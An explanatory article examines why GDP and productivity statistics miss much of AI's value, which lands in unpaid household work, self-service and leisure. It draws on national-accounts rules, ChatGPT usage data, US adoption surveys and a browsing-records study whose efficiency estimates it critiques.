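# Tracking AI's economic impact when its gains land in unpaid work and leisure

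## What does GDP leave out, and why does that matter for forecasting AI?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Forecasters often use GDP, and productivity figures that draw on the same data, to judge how much artificial intelligence (AI) has changed the economy. But people do much of what they do with AI at home and for free, such as asking a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap or talking to it for company. Most of the benefit isn't counted in these figures because nothing is sold.

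### What GDP measures

Statistical offices calculate GDP by the rules of an international manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Economic and Social Council made the newest edition, the 2025 SNA, the recommended standard in its resolution of 10 June 2025, *System of National Accounts 2025*.

Statisticians can calculate GDP from production or from spending. For production, they add up each producer's value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it used up. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and buys $40 of flour contributes $60. For spending, they add up consumption, investment and exports, then subtract imports. In principle, the two totals agree.

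Neither sum measures how well off people are. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 manual acknowledges that people everywhere use GDP as a sign of living standards, but adds that compilers routinely advise that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being".

### Where the production boundary runs

The production boundary is the rule for which activities count as production. The 2025 manual, whose text appears in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), starts from the broad test that an activity is productive if one person could do it for another. Cooking and childcare meet this test, but sleeping does not, and neither does exercise, since "Paying someone else to take exercise is no way to keep fit".

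GDP leaves out most services that household members produce for themselves, even when those services pass the broad test.

- Inside: goods that households make for their own use, such as vegetables, beer, firewood or electricity from rooftop solar panels; the rent that owner-occupiers would pay if they were tenants, which statisticians estimate and call imputed rent; and the wages of paid domestic staff.
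- Outside: unpaid cooking, cleaning, childcare, care of sick relatives, driving family members about, and small repairs. Documents and other "knowledge-capturing" products that people make for themselves also fall outside.

GDP counts purchased materials, such as the ingredients of a meal, whether a family cooks at home or eats out. It counts the work of cooking and serving only when the family eats out.

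The drafters give several reasons for excluding unpaid services. First, these services are self-contained. A farmer can decide after the harvest how much to eat and how much to sell, but a household decides to eat its own dinner before cooking it. Second, there are usually no prices for valuing the work. Third, they argue that it has little bearing on economic policy, because more unpaid cleaning raises no tax revenue and does not move the exchange rate. Finally, labour statistics use the same boundary. If unpaid housework counted as production, everyone who did it would become self-employed, and unemployment would nearly disappear by definition. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds that data are limited, since the United States began collecting time-use data every year only in 2003 and many countries have never run a nationally representative survey.

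Some of these reasons are weaker than others. In *Do-it-yourself digital*, the economist Diane Coyle disputes the claim that household services have little effect on the rest of the economy. From the 1950s, as more women took paid jobs, families in rich countries began to buy childcare and meals that they had once provided themselves. Some of the recorded growth in GDP came from this shift of uncounted work into the market. Coyle also questions the exception for housing. Statisticians impute rent for owner-occupied homes because the mix of owners and tenants varies between countries and over time, and without it GDP would fall whenever tenants bought their homes. She sees no difference in principle between choosing to rent or own a home and choosing to use a launderette or a washing machine at home. She cites British estimates for 2014 in which unpaid childcare was worth more than all imputed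 rent.

The 2025 manual acknowledges that the omission is a serious limitation for anyone interested in well-being, and it encourages countries to value unpaid household work in separate accounts. American statisticians have done so for nearly 30 years, according to BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*.

### Consumer surplus

Even for the purchases it counts, GDP records what people pay and misses any value they get beyond that. Economists call this extra value consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would pay for something minus what the buyer does pay.

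Suppose five people each have a letter in a language they cannot read. The most they would pay for a translation is $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10, respectively. These amounts, ordered from highest to lowest, form a demand curve. A translator charges $25, so three people buy, and the $75 they spend counts toward GDP. Their consumer surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and the price, which is $25, $15 and $5. The national accounts don't record this total of $45.

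Now a free program produces equally good translations. All five people use it, spending drops to zero and consumer surplus rises to $150. Of the $105 increase, $75 is money the first three people no longer pay, and $30 is new value to the two people who found the translator too expensive. The translator loses the $75, so society as a whole gains only the $30 plus the value of whatever the translator does with the freed time.

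Coyle notes that GDP at current prices has never included consumer surplus, because it only adds up transactions. Statisticians adjust real GDP for price changes, so it can capture part of the gain when a product gets cheaper or better, but they have little data for this adjustment when nobody ever pays for the product.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters look for it in output statistics because a lasting rise in output growth is the best-known effect of the Industrial Revolution, and some define transformative AI by a growth rate. Official output figures are also published regularly and follow the same rules across countries, so anyone can check a forecast against them.

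Steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics, and the income gains were surprisingly modest once they did, according to a column in the Gulf Times. A forecaster relying on such statistics could miss a transformation while it was under way. AI's impact may be even harder to track, because a large share of it may fall on unpaid work and leisure, whereas steam and electricity worked largely through factories and businesses that sold their output.

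### Three routes out of the accounts

AI's value can escape GDP through unpaid chores, through self-service and through leisure.

GDP's production boundary excludes both the hours people spend on unpaid chores and the results, so halving those hours with AI doesn't by itself change GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give travel planning and personal finance as examples. They cite the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did because it altered how people, especially women, spent their days. GDP included washing machine sales, but a free chatbot that takes over household paperwork adds nothing to it unless people spend the hours they save on paid work.

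Self-service is doing a task for oneself, unpaid, instead of buying it from a business. When AI makes this easy enough, people stop buying the service. Coyle retells an example of this pattern that the economist Gary Becker gave in 1965. Safety and electric razors let men shave at home, without walking to the barber and waiting in line. Barbers turned to haircuts, and the recorded productivity of barbershops did not rise, although a shave now took far less time and money to produce.

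Coyle finds the same shift in British banking, where the number of branches fell by 34 per cent from 2003 while the share of adults who bank online rose from 30 to 63 per cent between 2007 and 2017. Customers now do some of the work clerks used to do. She also reports that measured productivity in British finance has fallen by about 18 per cent since 2008, but this is weaker evidence because the period includes the financial crisis, and self-service can explain only an unknown part of the fall.

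Leisure is outside GDP for a different reason: one person can't do it for another, so it fails even the broad test of production. If AI makes free time more enjoyable, or gives people more of it, the accounts change only if people's purchases change. A free AI game can replace a paid one, for example, so that recorded spending falls while the player's enjoyment rises. The 2025 rules also treat unpaid use of AI to write songs or stories for fun as leisure. The economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin estimated in 1972 that leisure, valued at market wages, was worth about as much as the whole of conventional GDP.

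### One tax return, three households

Tax preparation shows how the same improvement can look different in GDP depending on whether people buy a service or do the work themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates in its *Supporting Statement* for tax year 2025 that Americans will spend $49.8 billion on software, preparers and other costs, and 1.95 billion hours of their own time, which the agency values at $42.0 billion. The national accounts record the spending but not the hours.

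A filer without business income spends an average of 8 hours and $160 on a tax return, and the IRS puts the total burden at $310, which implies that an hour of the filer's time is worth about $19. The three invented households below use that rate, and in each case the return is as accurate as before.

The first household used to pay a preparer $300 and spend two hours gathering papers. It now does its tax return in five hours with a free chatbot. Its recorded spending falls by $300. Subtracting $57 for its three extra hours of work leaves it $243 better off.

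The second household always did its own tax return, which took six hours. With a free chatbot, it takes two. GDP does not change, but the household gains four hours, worth $76.

The third household pays $20 a month for an AI subscription, which it uses for its tax return and much else during the year. GDP rises by $240. If the household would have paid up to $400 for the year, it gains $160 in consumer surplus.

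| Household | What changes | First effect on GDP | Gain to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops its preparer | $300 fee becomes three more hours of its own time | −$300 | $243 |
| Already did its own return | Six hours become two | $0 | $76 |
| Buys a subscription | Pays $240 a year for something worth $400 to it | +$240 | $160 |
| All three together | | −$60 | $479 |

The household that gains the most is the one that lowers GDP. Together, the three households are $479 better off, but recorded output is $60 lower.

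The GDP column shows only the first effect, which later effects can reverse. The first household will probably spend its $300 on something else, as Coyle observes of people who stopped using travel agents. If it does, and the preparer finds other work, GDP returns to roughly its old level, and the economy produces something else in addition to the tax return. Until the preparer finds that work, their lost income makes the gain to society smaller than the household's $243. The subscription may also add less than $240 to GDP. The household might cancel another service to afford it, and if the AI company is foreign, the payment is an import, which statisticians subtract. If the second household used its four hours for paid work, GDP would rise.

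The gains in the last column depend on the chatbot getting the return right. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports a study from Loyola University Chicago in which chatbots answered a simple tax question incorrectly two-thirds of the time. A penalty for one mistake could wipe out the first household's $243.

In polling by the software company Adobe, 26 per cent of respondents turned to AI for their 2025 tax returns, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* describes them as people already using AI, while Shibu describes them as workers who plan to. Government Technology reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted four times as many tax-related queries in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, and that 30 per cent of them asked for help with forms or tax software. These figures don't show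 how many users had dropped a paid preparer, which would lower GDP, and how many had always done their own returns, in which case GDP would not change.

### What GDP does record of AI

Much AI activity reaches the national accounts. Subscriptions count as household consumption. The 2025 SNA also lists AI as a separate type of software, which should eventually make it easier to find in the investment figures.

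When businesses pay for AI by subscription or usage, statisticians usually treat the service as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour. If a law firm pays an AI company $1,000, the AI company's value added rises by $1,000 and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP rises only if the law firm then produces more, or produces something that statisticians recognise as better.

Spending on data centres and their chips is investment, and it adds to GDP as companies build and install them, minus the value of any imports. This spending shows up before most of the benefits the equipment is meant to deliver.

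Free use is hard to capture in GDP. Coyle and Poquiz compare OpenAI's 15.5 million subscribers, as of May 2025, with some 400 million weekly users, so only about one user in 25 was paying. The 2025 manual argues that the output of such free products is still counted, because paying customers cover the cost of the free version, or advertisers do and then recover the money in the prices of what they sell. But it concedes that this reasoning fails while a producer is growing fast, because the free use comes first and the revenue later. AI companies are in that position. Even when the revenue arrives, it reflects what the service earns, which may be far less than what it is worth to the people who use it for nothing.

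Coyle and Poquiz go further and argue that AI could lower measured output while making people better off. If a chatbot can reliably tell patients whether they need a doctor, GDP will count fewer appointments, though no one's care will be worse. They call this "output-saving technical change", a term from the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura. They acknowledge that total output may eventually rise as money and workers move to other uses. In the meantime, a forecaster who sees heavy use of AI and weak growth cannot tell from GDP alone whether AI is achieving little or producing benefits that people don't pay for.

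## How much AI use happens outside paid work?

Most of what people ask ChatGPT on its consumer plans is unrelated to their jobs, and more American adults use generative AI outside work than for work. These figures indicate how many people might be getting benefits that GDP misses, but they don't measure how large the benefits are, and the ChatGPT data leave out a lot of work use.

### What people send to ChatGPT

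Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer plans from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages. A language model labelled each one as work-related or not, and then by topic and by what the user wanted. The model was given up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, but not the user's occupation.

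The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew eightfold. Most of that growth came from people who already had accounts, so it was not mainly due to new users with more personal interests.

Three topics made up nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance (28 per cent) covers how-to advice, health and fitness tips, and tutoring, which accounted for 10 per cent of messages. Seeking information (21 per cent) is the most like a web search. Writing (28 per cent) is the most common use at work, and in about two-thirds of writing requests, users want ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they already have.

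OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work messages followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows accounts opened since October 2025. After six months, these users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August. They were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a document or a piece of code. Outside work, they mostly asked for information or advice.

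### What surveys of Americans find

OpenAI's records cover one company's product and only the people who use it. Surveys can also count people who use other products, or none.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI in their Real-Time Population Survey since 2024. Deming also co-wrote the ChatGPT study. For each wave, a commercial firm recruits about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online, and the economists weight the answers to match official employment data. They define generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and they ask workers separately about using it for their job and outside it.

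Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, combined the August and November 2024 survey waves and found that 33.7 per cent of adults used generative AI outside work, while 26.5 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. But only 5.2 per cent of adults had used it outside work every day in the previous week, while 9.0 per cent of workers had used it for their jobs every workday.

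Those first estimates were too low. Bick and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who answered no skipped the remaining questions. Some people may have answered no to finish the survey faster. In August 2025, the economists randomly assigned some respondents to a version that asked about use first. The share who reported having heard of generative AI was 88.4 per cent in the new version, compared with 79.6 per cent in the old one. The economists therefore raised their 2024 usage rates by five to six percentage points, and the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) puts overall use in late 2024 at 45 per cent instead of 39.6.

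The table uses the revised figures from three series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026): *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*; *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*; and *Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Any use (% of adults 18–64) | Outside work (% of adults 18–64) | For work (% of employed adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9 | 45.9 | 35.1 |
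| Q4 2025 | 55.9 | 49.7 | 40.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8 | 54.8 | 45.2 |

Among working-age Americans, personal use grew much faster than work use up to mid-2025, as it did in the ChatGPT data. Over the next year, work use rose by 10 points and personal use by 9, so a forecast that extended the 2024–25 trend would have overestimated the growth of personal use relative to work use.

The last two columns understate the gap between AI use for work and outside it, because one is a share of workers and the other a share of all adults. About 74 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had jobs in late 2024. If that still holds, the 45.2 per cent of workers who use generative AI for their jobs are about 34 per cent of all adults in this age group, compared with 55 per cent who use it outside work. On the same assumption, about 28 per cent use it only outside work, 7 per cent only for work, and 27 per cent for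 both.

"Outside work" is a broad category because the economists ask people without jobs only whether they use generative AI. A student's essay and an unemployed person's job applications therefore both count. Use outside work has also become more regular. In the third quarter of 2024, about 80 per cent of people who used generative AI outside work had done so in the previous week. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 87 per cent. In that quarter, 47.9 per cent of all adults had used it outside work in the previous week, according to *Use Last Week Outside of Work*.

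Other surveys give different levels, largely because they ask about different things. According to the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55 per cent of workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. The survey's examples of AI included voice recognition and machine learning, and 30 per cent of these users had not used AI at work in the past week. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and asked only about chatbots, which 38 per cent of employed adults used for work. CCIA's *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) puts personal use of each major tool at about twice work use or more. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, but its ratio is not far from the 55 to 34 ratio above.

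### Chores, learning, self-service and leisure

How a personal use escapes GDP depends on what the person would have done without AI.

| Kind of use | Examples | Route out of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | Planning meals, comparing products, filling in household forms | Unpaid chores: the hours saved were never in GDP |
| Self-service | Drafting a letter or translating a document that the user would have paid someone to do | Self-service: recorded spending falls, at least at first |
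| Learning | Homework help, practising a language | Any of the three, depending on what AI replaces |
| Leisure | Games, making pictures for fun, conversation | Leisure: GDP changes only if purchases do |

Much of the practical guidance and information that people get from ChatGPT probably helps with chores. Recipes, shopping advice and repair instructions all help with unpaid work at home. Browsing records support this. Schubert (2026), in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, reports that American households use ChatGPT mostly alongside productive tasks such as job searches and education.

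**Self-service.** In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked adults about using AI instead of hiring a person. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 4.5 per cent had done so, or about 12 million people. In the same survey, 57 per cent said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so roughly one in 13 adults in those households had used it instead of hiring someone. The most common purpose was finding information (35.1 per cent).

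That is the best available evidence on how often AI replaces a paid service, but it is imprecise. A respondent who skipped a doctor's appointment or cancelled some software might not think of it as "hiring". A freelancer who stopped paying an assistant might answer yes, although that is a business decision, not household self-service. The survey is also fairly small for measuring something so uncommon. The Census Bureau (2026) describes a sample of about 30,000 households, but *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, from the Phoenix Center, a think tank, is based on 7,209 adults.

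**Learning.** Under the broad test of production, teaching counts as production, but a student's own study time, like exercise, does not. Using a chatbot instead of a paid tutor is self-service, using it instead of a parent's homework help saves unpaid work, and an adult using it to learn Italian for pleasure is leisure. Learning can also raise GDP years later if it makes people more productive in their jobs. In the Census survey, 11.7 per cent of adults reported household use of AI for school projects.

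**Leisure** appears to be the smallest group, at least on ChatGPT. Games and role-play made up 0.4 per cent of messages in the 2025 study, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent, according to the United Nations University's summary. In Pew's survey, a quarter of adults or fewer used chatbots for fun, one in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer still used them for companionship. These figures probably understate leisure, because people who want an AI companion may choose a dedicated app, and some may not want to admit it to a pollster. Leisure use of ChatGPT may also be growing. Messages about images and other media had reached 7.8 per cent of the total by mid-2026, although some of those are for work.

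Topic labels alone cannot show how much AI use replaces other activities, or which ones. A question about a rash could replace a web search, a visit to the doctor or nothing at all, and the message would look the same in all three cases.

### Why message counts are a poor guide to value

People often use the share of messages unrelated to work to gauge where AI's benefits fall. In a passage that National Review quotes, Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on unpaid activity could be at least as large as its effect on paid work. That may be right, but the message share is weak evidence for it.

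First, OpenAI's figures leave out much of the work use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI expects this to understate business and technical use. OpenAI (2026) also omits some personal use by excluding users who give their age as under 18, few of whom are likely to be asking about a job.

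Second, messages differ enormously in how much computing they use. In an invented example, a short chat exchange takes 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A coding agent uses 5 million tokens to find and fix a software fault, because it works through many steps after a single request. If 73 of 100 chat exchanges are personal, adding that one coding job barely changes the personal share of messages but cuts the personal share of computing from 73 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Computing doesn't measure value either, since a one-line answer that sends someone to hospital in time is worth more than most software fixes.

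Third, labels can be wrong. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey of job tasks with chat records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15 per cent of OpenAI's chats were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer who edits a contract is doing legal work, but a classifier that doesn't know the user's job would label it as editing. The same problem could make it hard to tell work from personal use, since an email to a landlord might come from a tenant or from a letting agent.

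People also misreport their use, and not always in the same direction. The experiment with question order showed that Americans had understated theirs. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys of AI use at work and listed social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound good, among the possible reasons their estimates differed. According to TechInformed, the surveys estimated that about 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

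### Messages, users, computing and revenue

Personal use looks largest when measured by messages, making up about 73 per cent of those on ChatGPT's consumer plans in mid-2025. Its lead is smaller when measured by users, with about 55 per cent of working-age Americans using generative AI outside work and 34 per cent using it for work. Work probably accounts for a much larger share of computing than of messages, because coding agents use so much computing, though neither OpenAI's message data nor the surveys measure this.

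OpenAI also earns more per user from business seats than from consumer accounts. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* reports seven million ChatGPT Business seats, priced at $29 a month. About 3.9 per cent of weekly consumer users were paying in May 2025, on Coyle and Poquiz's figures. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, the average consumer user brought in about 78 cents a month, so one business seat at list price earned OpenAI as much as 37 consumer users. The comparison is rough, since some people pay for a personal plan and use it for work, and large customers may negotiate discounts.

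Few US households pay for AI. Parks Associates' *Only 16% of households use a paid version of an AI application* bases its figure on a survey of 8,018 US internet households in late 2025. Revenue therefore makes personal use look small, but like GDP, it leaves out the value of free use. Economists have to estimate that value in other ways, for example from the time free use saves or how much money people would want in return for giving it up.

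## Does AI save people time, and what do they do with it?

Workers who use AI in their jobs report saving roughly two hours a week. Browsing records suggest that people at home use ChatGPT for online chores and then spend more time on leisure sites. But the published estimate of how much faster the chores get is too unreliable to use. It is also unclear how much of the time saved at work becomes extra output.

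### Browsing records from American homes

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from Comscore, which measures web traffic. Households let Comscore install tracking software on their home computers in exchange for rewards such as free applications. The records cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, so the economists could see what the same household did online before and after ChatGPT's release. Most surveys cover a single point in time, and chat logs don't show what users do after they close the chatbot.

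To tell chores from leisure, the economists had a language model label about 160,000 websites, which account for nearly all browsing. Productive sites are for tasks such as shopping, studying, job hunting and looking up health information. Leisure sites are for games, films and social media. Mixed sites are used for both. Google counts as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. The productive label is a little broader than household production because it includes studying.

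By the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of the households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer at least once, but it took up only 0.4 per cent of all browsing time.

### The exposure score

Comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who loses their job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the job loss caused both. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, meaning something that made some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but had no other effect on how their browsing changed.

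They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For every site, the language model listed the five main things people do there and judged which of them ChatGPT could do instead. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five out of five, Google three, and Facebook and Netflix zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five. The average was 10.7 per cent.

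The economists then measured how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in 42,886 households. They compared households in the same income band, age band and metropolitan area, and adjusted for the broad types of site each had visited. Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. This effect is small but precisely estimated.

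The table shows their estimates of how adopting ChatGPT changed browsing time. The last two columns follow from their published coefficients and t-statistics.

| Type of site | Change in browsing time (log points) | Ratio to browsing without ChatGPT | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | +124 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | +151 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive | +1 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
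| Mixed | −29 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

A log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm. Log points are close to percentage changes only when the changes are small. A rise of 151 log points multiplies browsing time by e to the power 1.51, or about 4.5, an increase of about 350 per cent.

The ranges in the last column are wide. Productive browsing is "unchanged" in that the best estimate of the change is close to zero, but the data are also consistent with a fall of more than half or a near tripling.

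Leisure sites' share of browsing time rose 31 percentage points, and productive sites' share fell 21. Gaming sites gained share, while search and news sites lost it. In Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost*, Blank takes a mixed view of this because people get through tedious tasks more efficiently but don't seem to use the extra time to learn new skills.

Productive browsing on these computers took as long with ChatGPT as before, so the extra hours on leisure sites must have come from somewhere else, such as television, phones or sleep. The economists' case that ChatGPT saves time therefore depends on their model's estimate of how much productive browsing would have grown without it.

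### Why the increase applies to only a few households

The figure of 151 log points doesn't describe a typical ChatGPT user. Suppose two groups of 1,000 households are alike except that the second group's exposure is one standard deviation higher. By the end of 2024, about 25 more households in the second group have tried ChatGPT, and the group's average leisure browsing has grown by nearly 4 log points more. Dividing that extra growth by the extra share of households, about 2.5%, gives the 151 log points.

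The method attributes the whole difference in leisure browsing to those 25 households. They are 2.5 per cent of the group, so each would need an increase of about 150 log points to raise the group's average by nearly 4. Households that would have adopted ChatGPT anyway and households that would never adopt it are equally common in both groups and cancel out, so the estimate covers only households that adopted because of their earlier browsing habits. These are probably heavy users of reference and study sites, who have the most to gain from a chatbot.

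Dividing by such a small number also magnifies errors. If something other than ChatGPT raised the second group's leisure browsing by 1 log point, the estimate would be 40 log points too high.

Blank and colleagues also report a simple comparison between adopters and non-adopters of similar age, income and region. Leisure browsing grew by 39 log points (48 per cent) more among adopters, and productive browsing grew by 54 log points (71 per cent) more, so adopters increased their online chores more than their leisure. This comparison has the flaw that the instrument was meant to correct, but it shows that the main result depends on the instrument.

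### From browsing time to efficiency

Comscore records how long people spend on a site but not what they get done there. To estimate efficiency from these times, Blank and colleagues adapted a model that other economists had built to study how young men divide their leisure time.

1. Each extra hour on an activity is worth less than the one before. How quickly the benefit falls depends on a number, η (eta), that differs between activities. When η is below 1, the activity is a "time necessity". Once the bills are paid, there is little point in going back to them, so a faster tool means less time on the task. When η is above 1, the activity is a "time luxury", and people spend more time on it as it improves. In the model, ln(time) = (η − 1) × ln(efficiency) − η × ln(value of an hour), leaving out a term for tastes.

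2. ChatGPT makes productive tasks more efficient by an unknown proportion, δ (delta). At first, the economists assume that it does nothing for leisure.

3. They need to know how people divide extra online time when they have no new tool, so they look at rain, which keeps people indoors. When rain raises total browsing by 1 per cent, productive browsing rises by 0.93 per cent and leisure browsing by 1.37 per cent. Economists call these figures Engel elasticities.

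4. Adopters' leisure browsing rose by 151 log points. If they had divided their time as people do when it rains, their productive browsing would have risen by 0.93 ÷ 1.37, or 0.68, times as much. That is 102 log points.

5. It actually rose by 1 log point. The economists attribute the missing 101 log points to efficiency, which they convert to 176 per cent.

6. ChatGPT may improve leisure too, which would explain part of the shift. If the gain for leisure is up to half the gain for productive tasks, and η averages 0.9 across all online activities, the result can be as low as 76 per cent.

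This is the source of the range of 76 to 176 per cent. The model doesn't support reading this range as the increase in people's efficiency at digital chores, although Stanford's summary and the paper's introduction both present it that way.

By the formula in the first step, a faster tool changes how people divide their time only in proportion to 1 − η. The 101 log points therefore equal (1 − η) × ln(1 + δ), and the paper's results table correctly labels the figures "scaled" gains. Finding δ requires dividing by 1 − η. When η averages 0.9, its value for productive tasks is 0.93 × 0.9, or 0.84, so 1 − η is 0.16. Dividing 101 by 0.16 gives roughly 625 log points, which would make productive tasks about 520 times as efficient and cut a half-hour task to less than four seconds. The bottom of the range, 76 per cent, converts to about 32 times as efficient.

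Changing the assumptions doesn't make the result plausible, because every combination in the paper's table implies that productive tasks became at least 23 times as efficient. Blank and colleagues give the example of someone with a leaking tap, who might once have browsed for 20 to 30 minutes and can now get a repair guide from ChatGPT in under two. That is roughly 10 to 15 times as fast, on a task that suits a chatbot very well. An average gain of 23 times across all shopping, studying and job hunting is not credible.

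The problem probably lies in the 151 log points used in the model, or in the assumption that households divide all extra time as they do on rainy days. With figures from the simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters, the same model would imply that ChatGPT made chores less efficient. With Engel elasticities that the economists estimated without using rain, the top of the range would rise from 176 to 272 per cent. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert accepts that the assumptions are debatable but correctly says that they almost always imply very large gains, which here is a reason for doubt.

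### Other reasons for caution

The instrument is valid only if ChatGPT is the sole way 2021 browsing affected later changes in browsing. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and it could fail in two ways.

First, many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, including Quizlet, Edgenuity and MathXL. A household with a 16-year-old in 2021 had a 19-year-old in 2024, who may have moved on from homework to games for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The economists adjusted for types of site, which should remove some of this effect. They also found no difference in browsing trends between more and less exposed households in the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring.

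Second, the data leave out phones. If exposure also led people to use ChatGPT on their phones, more than 25 households in each 1,000 would have changed their behaviour, and the effect per household would be smaller than the estimate. The data also leave out offline time, so someone who watches films on a laptop instead of a phone or television appears to have gained leisure time.

Estimates for smaller groups also vary too much to be believable. For low-income households, the leisure estimate is 453 log points, which would mean 93 times as much leisure browsing. Among older households, productive browsing appears to rise tenfold.

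The evidence on what people use ChatGPT for is stronger because it doesn't depend on the instrument or the model. Blank and colleagues compared half-hour periods in which someone opened ChatGPT with browsing by similar households that never used it. Productive sites took up 80 per cent of the time in the ChatGPT periods, 25 points more than in the comparison group, and leisure sites took up 8 per cent, 14 points less. The comparison could miss cases in which ChatGPT replaced every other site, but it supports the view that people mostly use ChatGPT for chores and study. How much time this saves them is still unknown.

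### How much time workers report saving

For paid work, the main evidence is workers' own estimates. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues also use to track adoption, people who used generative AI for their job in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed without it. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series, expresses these estimates as a share of the hours worked by all employed Americans, including those who don't use AI.

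The share of work hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.6 per cent in late 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. That is 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. About 39 per cent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, so users saved about two and a quarter hours each on average, if they work average hours.

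Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent. Each hour of use therefore saved about 23 minutes at the start and 21 minutes at the end. On these figures, the total time saved grew because people used AI for more of their work, and the saving per hour of use did not increase even though the models improved.

The Census Bureau asked a very similar question in March 2026 and published the answers in August. Among workers who had used AI at work in the past week:

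| Time saved in the past week | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Needed extra time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

Taking the middle of each range, and six hours for the top group, gives an average of about two hours, which is close to the Real-Time Population Survey's figure. But the Census Bureau's definition of AI was broader, and both surveys asked people to guess how long a job would have taken if they had done it differently. If people overestimate that time, both estimates will be too high.

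The question also misses work that AI creates for other people. In Denmark, 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*).

### What happens to the time saved at work

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. About 25,000 people completed the survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours, and the economists compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

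They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for those who reported large benefits. Users who changed occupation had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

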